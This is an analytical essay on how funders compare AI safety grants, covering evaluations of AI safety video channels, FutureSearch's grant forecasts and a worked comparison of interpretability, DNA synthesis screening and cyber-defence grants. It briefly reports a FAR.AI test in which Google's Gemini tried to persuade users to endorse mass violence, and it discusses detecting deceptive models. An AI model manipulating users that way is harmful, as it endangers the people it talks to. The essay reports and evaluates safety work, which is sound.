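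Rethink Priorities says the tool helps users see how assumptions affect results but is inadequate for definitive comparisons. It later commissioned a review of neglected AI projects from the researcher Michael Dickens, who spent three months on it and set priorities without such a model. Dickens favoured advocacy for AI regulation over technical safety research, mainly because companies and philanthropists already spend far more on the research than on advocacy.

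### Minutes of video

Some inputs in these models aren't based on recorded data, so Abramovitch and Austin (2025), two evaluators connected with the small-grants platform Manifund, started with viewing data that is already collected automatically. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, they multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched. They adjusted the total for audience quality, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how much the evaluators agreed with that message, then divided by cost.

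Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. By comparison, Abramovitch and Austin calculated that, before adjusting for quality, paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and online advertising about 8.

The makers of the videos immediately disputed the numbers. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interviews and short clips, replied that the evaluators had greatly undercounted the minutes people spent on the clips and overstated the clips' cost threefold. His corrected figures gave 389 adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch accepted that the data might contain errors but defended counting Trazzi's unpaid weeks as a cost, and raised the cost estimate from $24,000 to $26,000. Using Trazzi's minutes and Abramovitch's cost gives about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar, so the disagreement over a few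 weeks' wages alone changes the estimate by a factor of three.

The ranking also depends on counting minutes watched rather than views. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the second produces more minutes. Dickens recalculated the results in views per dollar, and Trazzi's short clips moved to first place with 217, against 36 for the runner-up. Abramovitch replied that short clips rarely lead anyone to act. Data on how many viewers later changed career, gave money or wrote to a politician would help settle the argument, but none of them had any.

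80,000 Hours, which makes its own videos, thinks an hour of watching could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Even at the lowest value, the videos would fall within the range of programmes it considers worthwhile, so the uncertainty need not change its decision. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses viewing figures less cautiously, citing about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as a reason to train 20 new video makers. That figure is an average over existing channels, some of which had years to build an audience, and beginners could do much worse.

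### Forecasts with and without a grant

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tried to put many kinds of project on one scale by asking whether anyone outside each project will use its work. For *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (August 2026), an AI system examined 18 AI safety proposals seeking funding. For each proposal, FutureSearch chose a public action requiring significant effort or expense that an outsider might take by the end of 2028 because of the project's new work. The system estimated the probability of that action if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

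FutureSearch asks how a project's probability of success would change if the donor decided to give. Asking how often fully funded projects succeed would credit the grant with quality that was already there, because projects that receive large grants tend to be good ones. The forecast for a donation of zero also allows for other funders stepping in, so the gain is already counterfactual and needs no further discount.

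| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | Without the grant | With all of it | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
| Evitable | Two politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% | 1.7 |
| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 |
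| Transluce | Two AI companies or safety institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety organisations or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |

FutureSearch ordered its results by percentage points gained, which puts the campaign group ControlAI first with 31 points and Evitable second with 26. Dividing the points by the amount requested gives a very different order. AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, gains only 10 points but asks for $50,000, so it comes first of the 18. ControlAI falls to sixth and Evitable to 13th. FutureSearch warns that its order is not a ranking of merit, partly because the requests differ so much in size.

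Dividing the total gain by the total amount requested still gives only the average gain per dollar. ControlAI's first $250,000 is forecast to add 15 points and the remaining $750,000 to add 16, so the first part adds nearly three times as much per dollar. A donor using these forecasts would often do better to fund parts of several requests than all of one.

Neither ranking accounts for differences in the value of the outcomes. If 250 parliamentary supporters are worth more than about 6.5 times as much as two adopted research outputs, ControlAI provides more value per dollar. FutureSearch leaves that comparison to the donor. It used adoption as a proxy for impact because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it, whereas signatures and official citations are on record. Adoption is some evidence that people with a stake in the subject found the work useful. But a company might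 adopt a tool and still miss a dangerous model, and parliamentarians may sign a statement and never vote on a law.

The gains also depend on the target FutureSearch chose. ControlAI already had 120 to 130 supporters who met the criteria. The grant would have seemed to add almost nothing if the target had been 130, which ControlAI would probably have reached without the donor, or 1,000, which it would almost certainly have missed even with the grant.

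Transluce makes tools for examining AI models. FutureSearch thinks many developers and institutes already use these tools privately, and that the obstacle is getting two of them to report it publicly. It thinks money would help mainly by strengthening norms of disclosure. A grant could therefore raise the forecast even if no developer inspected its models more carefully.

Timaeus is the clearest interpretability case on the list. Because it is now part of the well-funded Resolution, $589,000 from another donor would barely change the chance that its methods are adopted. This low gain is little evidence about the quality of its research, and a similar group without a well-funded parent organization might gain much more from the same money.

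FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude with the same instructions. Claude put ControlAI's chance without the grant at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because it accepted the group's own count of supporters without questioning it. For GPAI Policy Lab, which is developing ways to verify how companies train AI, Claude's figure was 28% and FutureSearch's was 11%, partly because Claude found favourable evidence that FutureSearch had missed. These differences are as large as most of the forecast gains from funding. An error may affect the forecasts with and without the grant about equally, so the estimated gain could be more accurate than either forecast. But nobody can observe both outcomes for the same proposal. FutureSearch, which sells the forecasting tool, will have to wait until the end of 2028 to check even the forecasts that match what donors actually did.

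### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell publishes detailed cost-effectiveness estimates for health charities, with spreadsheets that let readers change the assumptions. Donors to AI safety have nothing comparable. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of, for example, how much $10 million to a given organisation would reduce extinction risk. Several donor advisers and grantmakers replied, and none mentioned the Center for AI Safety's research-year models, although these were only two years old.

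Dickens answered that nobody could produce such an estimate with anything like GiveWell's rigour. An evaluator could produce a very rough one, but would have to make up some of the inputs. Readers would disagree about those inputs, and changing them would radically change the result. Dickens still thinks people should make more such estimates.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at what is now Coefficient Giving and had earlier worked at GiveWell, pointed to how quickly the field changes. One of the health studies that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication. Interpretability methods can come into and go out of fashion within a few years, and an election can suddenly make an organisation with ties to one party much less effective. An estimate may therefore be out of date before it influences many donations. Zabel also thought that AI safety had far fewer small and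 medium-sized donors who would respond to published estimates. That argument was reasonable in 2025 but will weaken if many new donors arrive, as expected.

Comparing AI safety with health charities also involves philosophical questions, such as how much future people count. Neel Nanda suggested that evaluators state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra $1 million would achieve if those assumptions were true. This would avoid much of the disagreement. Two funders who value future generations differently could still use the same estimate of how often an interpretability method catches a deceptive model, then apply their own values to it.

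Austin Chen, Manifund's founder and one of the two evaluators of the video makers, gave several reasons why such analyses are rarely published. Few people are good at them, and those people may not want to criticize colleagues publicly in a small field where opinions already travel by word of mouth. Large grantmakers can show their analyses privately to the donors who need them, and would gain little from publishing them. Funders could solve some of these problems, for instance by paying evaluators who do not depend on the field for their next job. But in April 2026 Chen reported that the video comparison was the only such analysis Manifund had published and that it was not preparing any others.

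### What donors use instead

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, considers a grant's cost-effectiveness along with what would happen without the money, the record of similar work, the ability of the people involved and the ways the grant could do harm. According to its *Grantmaking*, Longview recommends a grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional. Its reports to donors include the strongest argument against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve.

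Outsiders could use those predictions to check Longview's judgement over time, but most of the reports are private. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million in 2025, while the fund that reports to the public received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private AI fund that supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and offers its report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Secrecy allows the fund to support confidential projects, but it also prevents small donors from telling whether Longview's cost-effectiveness estimates are better than those for the video makers.

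Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, publishes its reasoning but no estimates of benefit per dollar. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling more than $1 million and justifies each by the gap it would fill. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. An earlier FAR.AI test had shown Google's Gemini trying to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then built its own tests and reduced such behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. That change to a product is better evidence of adoption than a citation. A reader still can't tell whether the next $500,000 would do more good at FAR.AI or at an organisation that Founders Pledge turned down.

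*We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a newer project, a public database of organisations and researchers who need money, with comments and endorsements from experienced grantmakers. A donor with $500,000 should be able to find, say, 15 projects that several trusted people recommend. Endorsements are much quicker to produce than cost-effectiveness estimates and can draw on knowledge that the estimates leave out. But like the ratings in the IAPS survey, they don't show how much better one project is than another, so they give little help in deciding how much each should get.

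Brooks acknowledges that the site could encourage popularity contests or direct money to harmful projects. In June, Brooks announced its first round of grants (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026), which offered $5,000 to $50,000 per project and had Abramovitch as one of three reviewers. A commenter suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately before they read one another's, to see how much they were following the first person to comment. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for that round. Five endorsements on the site may therefore contain much less information than five independent assessments.

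## A worked comparison of the three interventions

Endorsements may help our foundation find good applicants, but it needs a common unit to choose between interpretability, synthesis screening and cyber-defence. We measure each by the expected deaths it would avert among people alive today, without discounting, if it received the full $100 million. Only four of the 14 inputs come from a source. The other ten are assumptions, which another analyst could reasonably set differently.

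| Intervention | Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Yearly epidemic risk without and with safeguards | 1.25% and 0.4% | Sourced: Forecasting Research Institute |
| | Share of the fall due to screening | Half | Assumed |
| | Rise in the chance of a mandate | 5 percentage points | Assumed |
| | Duration of the effect | 5 years | Assumed |
| | Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | Sourced: Righetti |
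| Interpretability | Chance that AI kills everyone | 5% | Assumed |
| | Chance of catching what other methods miss | 2% | Assumed |
| | Chance that developers act on the finding | 50% | Assumed |
| | Share of the progress due to the grant | 10% | Assumed |
| | People alive | 8 billion | Sourced: population figures |
| Cyber-defence | Cost per flaw found, repaired and patched | $50,000 | Assumed |
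| | Share that attackers would have exploited | 2% | Assumed |
| | Average loss per exploited flaw | $10 million | Assumed |
| | Value of a statistical life | $8.75 million | Sourced: Righetti, from a US agency |

### Screening

In the experts' influenza scenario, model safeguards and compulsory screening together lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If compulsory screening accounts for half of that, or 0.425 points, and the grant raises the chance of a mandate by five percentage points, then the grant lowers the yearly risk by 0.021 points and averts an expected 0.00106 epidemics over five years.

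At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the smallest size the forecast covers, the grant averts 106 expected deaths at $940,000 each. At 10 million deaths, the cost falls to $9,400 per expected death averted. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million, the grant averts about 2,660 expected deaths at $38,000 each.

There is some justification for crediting screening with half the fall in risk. The earlier calculation for two equally strong, independent measures gave screening 0.54 points if it came first and 0.31 if it came second, an average of 0.425. Economists call this average over all possible orders a Shapley value, and use it to avoid counting the same benefit twice. NunoSempere considers Shapley values an unattainable ideal for existential risk, because nobody can observe the world with each combination of projects missing. The calculation here relies on the assumption of equal strength instead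 of those observations. Half the fall is also 34% of the total risk, close to RAND's estimate that compulsory screening in the EU would stop 35% of attacks.

Raising the chance of a mandate by five percentage points for five years is equivalent to bringing forward a mandate that is certain to pass by three months, which may be easier to judge. Hopkins counts 18 American federal actions on screening in the four years since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. But the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private market appeared only in January 2026, and Congress has been passing fewer laws than ever. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt a law in 2027, so a grant can't add much to the chance of it passing, though it might affect the details.

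An American law alone would produce a smaller fall than the experts forecast, because their forecast assumed a requirement in all the major economies. American buyers account for 30–40% of world purchases of synthetic DNA. Hopkins thinks US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, once the foreign suppliers that sell to those buyers are counted. Halving the effect raises the cost to $75,000 per death averted at Righetti's average. Some of those orders also fall under the federal funding policy of November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that Congress can cover everyone else with text that has already been written. If so, a grant would need to pay for less drafting and more persuasion.

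The average size of an epidemic is uncertain too. Righetti found that most estimates based on past epidemics imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out events that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. The cost per death averted is $235,000 if the average is 0.4 million deaths and $21,000 if it is 4.5 million.

### Interpretability

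No survey or trial provides inputs for interpretability, so the estimate multiplies four guesses. A 5% risk times 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1 gives a reduction in risk of 0.00005, or half a basis point. With eight billion lives at stake, the grant averts 400,000 expected deaths at $250 each.

The middle factors in the chain are consistent with the experiments. A 2% chance of catching what other methods miss, multiplied by a 50% chance that developers act, removes 1% of the risk. The earlier calculation from AuditBench's detection rates gave 0.9%, though it also contained three guesses. The last factor, a 10% share of progress for $100 million, looks generous. If progress is proportional to spending, it implies that everyone, including the AI companies, will spend a total of $1 billion on interpretability over the relevant years. If they spend $5 billion, the share is 2% and the cost rises to $1,250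 per death averted.

Half a basis point for $100 million is $200 million per basis point. NunoSempere's simulation of AI safety research as a whole has a median of $26.7 million per basis point, so on these assumptions our foundation would do better to fund average AI safety research. The same estimate works out to $250 per death averted, a twentieth of the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through a good health charity. The cost per death averted is more useful to a donor deciding whether to leave global health, while a donor already committed to AI safety can compare options by their cost per basis point.

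The mean cost in the same simulation is misleading. It is $93.8 billion per basis point, about 3,500 times the median, because researchers achieved almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes the cost per unit of benefit in those cases enormous. Averaging the benefit instead gives 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point. An analyst choosing where to spend a fixed budget should use the second method, averaging the deaths averted across scenarios and then dividing the cost by that average.

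The chain also leaves out harm. NunoSempere thinks interpretability has little potential to cause harm, but a reassuring test result could lead a company to release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. In this example, the whole field removes 1% of the risk. If false reassurance added 0.5%, it would halve the benefit, and if it added more than 1%, interpretability would rank last.

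### Cyber-defence

For cyber-defence, the estimate is flaws fixed × share that attackers would have exploited × average loss per exploited flaw. DARPA's follow-up work cost about $17,000 per live flaw found. If finding, repairing and patching each flaw costs $50,000, a $100 million grant fixes 2,000 flaws. If attackers would have exploited 2% of these before anyone else repaired them, the grant prevents attacks through 40 flaws. At an average loss of $10 million per flaw across all its victims, the grant saves $400 million.

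The programme saves $4 for every $1 spent, which would satisfy most finance ministries. The same programme looks very poor when its $400 million in savings is divided by $8.75 million per life, which gives 46 deaths averted at $2.2 million each. This conversion treats avoiding $8.75 million of losses as equal to preventing one death, and at that rate even a profitable investment counts as averting few deaths.

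Righetti lists values of a statistical life from $1.3 million to $8.75 million, which depend partly on whether the analyst uses American or worldwide data. At the lowest value, the same savings count as 308 deaths averted, at a cost of $325,000 each.

The conversion also treats a dollar lost as equally bad whoever loses it. Righetti points out that $100 of damage probably hurts a New York banker much less than a rural Kenyan farmer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar lost in a country with an average income of $920 a year does 59 times as much harm as one lost where the average is $54,500. Our foundation could therefore do far more good by protecting a mobile payment system in a poor country than by protecting an American hospital chain with the same expected loss in dollars.

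A fair comparison also has to count economic losses for the other interventions. By Righetti's figures, an average epidemic causes $1.43 trillion in economic damage, or about $570,000 per death. The screening grant would prevent an expected $1.5 billion of economic damage, nearly four times as much as the cyber grant. Counting these savings would add 7% to screening's benefit if a life is valued at $8.75 million, or 44% if it is valued at $1.3 million. The main estimates leave them out because they are too small to change the ranking of the interventions.

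### How severity determines the ranking

| | Cyber-defence | Screening | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events prevented | 40 | 0.00106 | 0.00005 |
| Deaths per event | 1.1 (converted from $10 million) | 2.5 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths averted | 46 | 2,660 | 400,000 |
| Cost per death averted | $2.2 million | $38,000 | $250 |

Cyber-defence ranks first and interpretability last by events prevented, and the order reverses when ranked by deaths averted. Screening prevents 21 times as many events as interpretability, but an AI catastrophe kills 3,200 times as many people as an average epidemic, so interpretability comes out 150 times as cost-effective as screening at averting deaths.

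The ranking therefore depends mainly on assumptions about severity. The experiments, price data and surveys in earlier sections are mostly about how often an intervention works and what it costs, and those figures could change by a factor of ten without changing the order. The most important number is how many people an AI catastrophe would kill on average, which nobody has measured and which is set to everyone alive in the chain.

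### How uncertain factors combine

Suppose each of the four factors in the interpretability chain has a 90% range from a third of its stated value to three times that value. If every factor were really three times its stated value, the true benefit would be 81 times the estimate. But each factor has only a 5% chance of being above its range, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all four are is about 1 in 160,000.

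Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms. When independent errors are added, their variances add, so the width of the combined range grows with the square root of the number of factors:

*√4 × ln 3 = 2 × ln 3 = ln 9*

The 90% range for the result therefore runs from a ninth of the estimate to nine times it. This ninefold range is much wider than the threefold range of each factor, so NunoSempere's claim that multiplying many wide distributions often produces narrower ones is true only in comparison with the 81-fold range.

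The calculation assumes that every factor could be too low or too high by the same multiple, which is only roughly right. For example, the true chance that developers act can't be three times the 50% estimate, because that would be 150%.

Correlated errors cancel less than independent ones. If *n* factors are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of *r* on the logarithmic scale, the square root of *n* becomes the square root of *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With four factors, a correlation of 0.5 widens the range from ninefold to 32-fold, and a correlation of 1 widens it to 81-fold. Errors are likely to be correlated when one person makes all the guesses, since someone optimistic about what interpretability can detect may also be optimistic about what companies will do with the results.

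Correlation between the factors also affects the best single estimate. If the factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. With a correlation of 0.5 and threefold ranges, the true average is nearly four times that product, because the cases in which every factor is large at once raise it so much. Righetti found a strong effect of this kind in the biology model. Raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who attempt an attack to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. The two might well rise together, because an attack that seems more likely to succeed may tempt more people to try.

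The risk of catastrophe and the share of safety findings that companies act on probably move in opposite directions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe risk of 75% if companies develop AI at full speed, and 8% in one case where a regulator caps the risk they may run each month. Replacing the 5% risk in the interpretability chain with 75% would lower the cost from $250 to $17 per death averted. But the 75% figure assumes that companies are racing, and racing companies would be less likely to delay a model because of a worrying test. If they acted on 5% of the findings instead of 50%, the cost would be $167, not far from the original $250. An analyst who combines a risk estimate that assumes racing with a response rate that assumes caution will greatly overestimate the benefit.

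Righetti calls the opposite mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People who estimate a long chain of steps often forget that each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so they choose probabilities that are too low. A graduate who has made a virus is probably unusually skilled and determined, and more likely than most to avoid the police. Similarly, a developer might find it hard to ignore evidence strong enough to expose a model that had passed every other test, in which case 50% is too low.

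The reliability of interpretability's 150-fold lead over screening depends on how uncertain the factors in each estimate are. If the screening estimate also has four independent factors with threefold ranges, the ratio of the two estimates is uncertain by a factor of 22 in either direction, and screening has about a 1 in 250 chance of being better. If all eight factors have tenfold ranges, that chance rises to about 1 in 10. Tenfold ranges are more believable, given how far experts disagree about the risk from AI. Correcting for the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high would also reduce the lead.

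### What would reverse the ranking

| Change to the main estimates | Cyber-defence | Screening | Interpretability | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million | $38,000 | $250 | Interpretability |
| Yearly epidemic risk is 0.2% before safeguards | $2.2 million | $235,000 | $250 | Interpretability |
| Epidemics kill 100,000; a life is worth $1.3 million | $325,000 | $940,000 | $250 | Interpretability |
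| Grant makes a mandate certain for five years | $2.2 million | $1,900 | $250 | Interpretability |
| An AI catastrophe kills 10 million on average | $2.2 million | $38,000 | $200,000 | Screening |
| All four interpretability factors are four or five times lower | $2.2 million | $38,000 | $125,000 | Screening |
| Only benefits in the next two years count | $2.2 million | No benefit | No benefit | Cyber-defence |
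| Only extinction counts (cost per basis point) | No benefit | $94 billion | $200 million | Interpretability |

**Size of harm.** Screening overtakes interpretability if an AI catastrophe would kill fewer than about 53 million people on average. Many of the feared accidents and attacks, such as an AI system disabling power grids, could kill fewer than that. A funder who expects mostly disasters of this kind should prefer screening, even if they accept the 5% risk estimate. Cyber-defence overtakes screening only if epidemics are small and economic losses are weighted heavily, as in the third row, or if the grant prevents a very large attack. A 10% chance of averting one $10 billion disaster would lower the cost of cyber-defence to $625,000 per death averted, which beats screening if epidemics kill 100,000 people but not if they kill 2.5 million.

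No single reasonable change to interpretability's four factors reverses the order of the interventions, but a sceptic who lowers all four can easily reverse it. Such a sceptic might assume a 1% chance of catastrophe (as Jones did), a 0.5% chance of catching what other methods miss, a 10% chance that developers act and a 2% share of the progress. None of these values looks extreme by itself, but together they reduce the benefit 500-fold, to 800 expected deaths averted at $125,000 each.

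Even a grant that made screening compulsory everywhere for five years would cost $1,900 per death averted, more than seven times the interpretability estimate. Screening would overtake interpretability only if developers acted on fewer than 1 in 300 interpretability findings. The chance that screening is adopted matters more in the comparison with cyber-defence. If epidemics kill 100,000 people, screening is more cost-effective than cyber-defence only if the grant raises the chance of a mandate by at least about two percentage points.

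**The baseline for epidemics.** The 1.25% forecast assumes conditions that may not occur. If screening reduces the risk by the same proportion, the median forecast of 0.2% that Parry and colleagues found after the laboratory trial raises the cost to $235,000 per death averted. Their forecast also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people, so the average death toll could be lower than the one used here. If a later trial found that a quarter of beginners succeeded with AI, the median forecast for that case, 0.7%, would lower the cost to $67,000.

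**Only existential outcomes.** A funder who counts only extinction needs to know what share of human-caused epidemics would cause it. If the share is 1 in 10,000, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume in their model of laboratory research, the screening grant reduces extinction risk by about a thousandth of a basis point. That is a cost of $94 billion per basis point, far above the $3 billion that NunoSempere treats as a maximum. The grant would be as cost-effective as interpretability if about 1 in 21 such epidemics caused extinction. Cyber-defence contributes nothing on this measure unless the foundation directs it at something like preventing the theft of a dangerous AI model.

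A funder who counts only the next two years should choose cyber-defence, because a screening mandate or a reliable test for deceptive models would probably take at least that long. Over five years, interpretability stays ahead of screening if only 1% of its benefit arrives in time. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of 10¹⁶ future life-years, counting later generations multiplies the benefit of interpretability by about 30,000. It also multiplies the benefit of screening by about 10,000, since a few epidemics could end in extinction, so the ratio of interpretability's benefit to screening's grows only from 150 to 470.

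Comparisons within a field are much less sensitive to these choices. In Gan's model of how an AI company divides its computing power, the probability of catastrophe under one policy ranges from 43% to 58%, depending on the assumptions about safety research. Yet taking computing power from the development of stronger models always reduces risk by 22–28% more than taking the same amount from customers, because an error about safety research affects both options similarly. The estimates for two interpretability groups applying to our foundation likewise share the 5% risk, the eight billion lives and most of the doubt about whether developers will act, so the foundation can leave those numbers out and ask which group would make more progress per dollar. Interpretability and DNA screening have almost no inputs in common, so every error in either chain of estimates directly affects the comparison.

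## Errors that distort the estimates

Of our three proposals, interpretability has the highest estimated benefit and the weakest evidence. A funder should be wary of that combination, because weak evidence allows large errors, and an option can rank first either because it is the best or because its estimate has the largest error in its favour.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 0.85, so a funder who chooses that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 30 projects, the expected shortfall rises to about 2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It arises even when each estimate is unbiased, because the funder picks the highest one.

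Real differences between projects weaken the curse. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper gave much smaller overestimates, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.)

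When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the highest is still the best choice, and the funder's only mistake is to expect too much from it. Unequal uncertainty can make the highest estimate the wrong choice. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, but gave half of the estimates errors four times as large as the rest. A funder who took the highest estimate chose one of the more uncertain charities 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring those charities saved nearly twice as many lives in the simulation.

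Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the analyst would have expected from a project of that kind before estimating it. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the formula is

*corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true values across projects, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The larger *e* is, the closer the estimate moves to the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

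Estimates for AI risk tend to be wrong by factors, so it makes sense to apply the formula to powers of ten. Let the typical project score 0 (10⁰, or 1 times as good as typical) and let *s* be 0.5. Suppose an analyst puts interpretability at 100 times the typical project and screening at 10 times, with a much larger error for interpretability:

| | Interpretability | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, compared with a typical project | 100 times | 10 times |
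| Estimate in powers of ten | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the estimate (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Corrected median in powers of ten | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Corrected median | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| Corrected mean | 4.3 times | 4.4 times |

Screening ranks first by median. The means, which matter more for expected benefit, are nearly equal because interpretability's value remains more uncertain after the correction and a few very good outcomes raise its mean.

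In the worked comparison, interpretability led by a factor of 150 instead of 10. With the same prior and errors, and screening still at 10 times the typical project, the correction would reduce that lead to a factor of about 1.4 when comparing medians and 1.7 when comparing means.

The prior is itself a guess. A standard deviation of 0.5 means that 90% of projects are within a factor of about 7 of the typical one. If 90% were within a factor of 15 instead, the two medians would be equal. If the standard deviation were 1, interpretability would be estimated at 10 times the typical project and screening at 6.3 times. Nobody has measured this spread for AI projects, and titotal warns that a correction based on bad guesses could make the estimates worse.

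GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the optimiser's curse, partly because the inputs needed for a correction are hard to estimate. But it cuts the estimated benefit of deworming to 13% of what the main study found, because the evidence comes almost entirely from a single experiment. Shrinking that figure again for the same weakness would count the weakness twice.

But leaving out the prior is also a guess, because it sets *w* to 1, which is correct only if the estimate has no error or if true values are spread infinitely widely. It is more sensible to try several priors and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the funder could pay for better evidence before making a large grant. If further tests halved the error in the interpretability estimate to 0.5 and the estimate stayed at 100, the corrected median would rise from 2.5 to 10 times the typical project.

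The curse also affects experiments that compare several methods and report the best. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found in *Valuing Winners* that no correction works best in every such case, and that using the winner's uncorrected result works best when the differences between methods are large. AuditBench ran each tool about 900 times, so the 58% success rate of its best tool is probably only slightly too high. The curse matters far more when a funder compares that tool's field with DNA screening.

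### Missing steps and double counting

Shrinkage corrects for random error but not for structural errors, such as leaving out a step between the grant and the benefit. Our screening estimate omits four steps between the passing of a law and the fall in risk: a regulator has to enforce the law, suppliers have to comply, the software has to detect the dangerous sequence, and staff have to refuse the order. If each step has a 70% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four succeed 24% of the time, and an estimate that omits them is about four times too high.

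Before adding a step, though, the analyst should check whether another number already includes it. The experts who forecast the effect of compulsory screening may have allowed for poor compliance. RAND's estimate that an EU law would stop 35% of attacks already allows for buyers who order from abroad, so reducing it again for them would count them twice. Analysts can also omit benefits. An interpretability grant may train people who later do more useful safety work of another kind, but an estimate that includes only the steps from finding a fault to stopping a release leaves out that benefit.

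Double counting is common when several funders contribute to one result. Suppose a screening law would avert 900 deaths and requires a study, a legal draft and a campaign, each funded by a different foundation for $10 million. Each foundation can truthfully say that the law would not exist without its grant, so it reports averting 900 deaths at about $11,000 per death. Together the foundations claim 2,700 deaths averted, but they spent $30 million to avert 900, or about $33,000 per death.

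This can lead to bad decisions as well as overstated results in annual reports. Suppose a health charity could avert a death for $20,000. Each foundation compares 900 deaths averted through the law with 500 through the charity, and chooses the law. But if all three had given to the charity, they would have averted 1,500 deaths. Dividing the credit equally, as a Shapley value does here, credits each foundation with 300 deaths averted through the law, so each chooses the charity. If the other two have already spent their money on the law, however, the third should count all 900, because the law's passage now depends only on its decision.

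A similar problem has already arisen in interpretability. Early donors to Timaeus counted part of Coefficient Giving's later $160 million grant to Resolution as a result of their own gifts. If Coefficient Giving credits all of Resolution's research to its grant, adding the two claims will count some of the benefit twice.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Correlated inputs affected the interpretability chain in the worked comparison. They can also distort the cyber-defence estimate, because attackers prefer the flaws that pay best. Suppose a tenth of all flaws could cause losses of $91 million each and the rest $1 million each, for an average of $10 million. If attackers would have exploited 40 of the flaws that a grant repairs, an analyst using the average would estimate savings of $400 million. If all 40 were among the costly tenth, the savings would be about $3.6 billion. The analyst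 needs the average loss from the flaws that attackers would have exploited.

Biosecurity estimates can be too high when they ignore the correlation between extinction risk and the size of the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the two separately, although a riskier world will probably have a shorter future. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1% biological risk and 10¹⁶ future life-years and the other with a 2% risk and 10¹⁴ life-years, multiplying the average risk by the average number of life-years overstates the expected loss nearly ninefold.

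### Effects of uncertain sign

Some projects could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Interpretability research, for example, could bring dangerous AI closer, because researchers who understand how a model works may also find ways to make it more capable. In the worked comparison, the $100 million interpretability grant reduces the risk of catastrophe by half a basis point. If another year of preparation would lower that risk from 5% to 4.5%, or by 50 basis points, then bringing dangerous AI forward by four days would cancel the grant's entire benefit.

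*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models this problem for alignment research in general. In the model, part of each dollar improves safety and the rest speeds up AI development. If the second part is too large, extra funding does more harm than good. The model is theoretical, and the paper has no data on how large that part is for interpretability.

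Tools that find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. DARPA required its finalists to release their systems for free, which helps hospitals but also anyone who wants to attack them. Of the 2,000 flaws repaired in the worked comparison, attackers would have exploited 40. If the same tools led attackers to 40 equally costly flaws that nobody had repaired, the programme would have no net benefit. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then target users who haven't updated.

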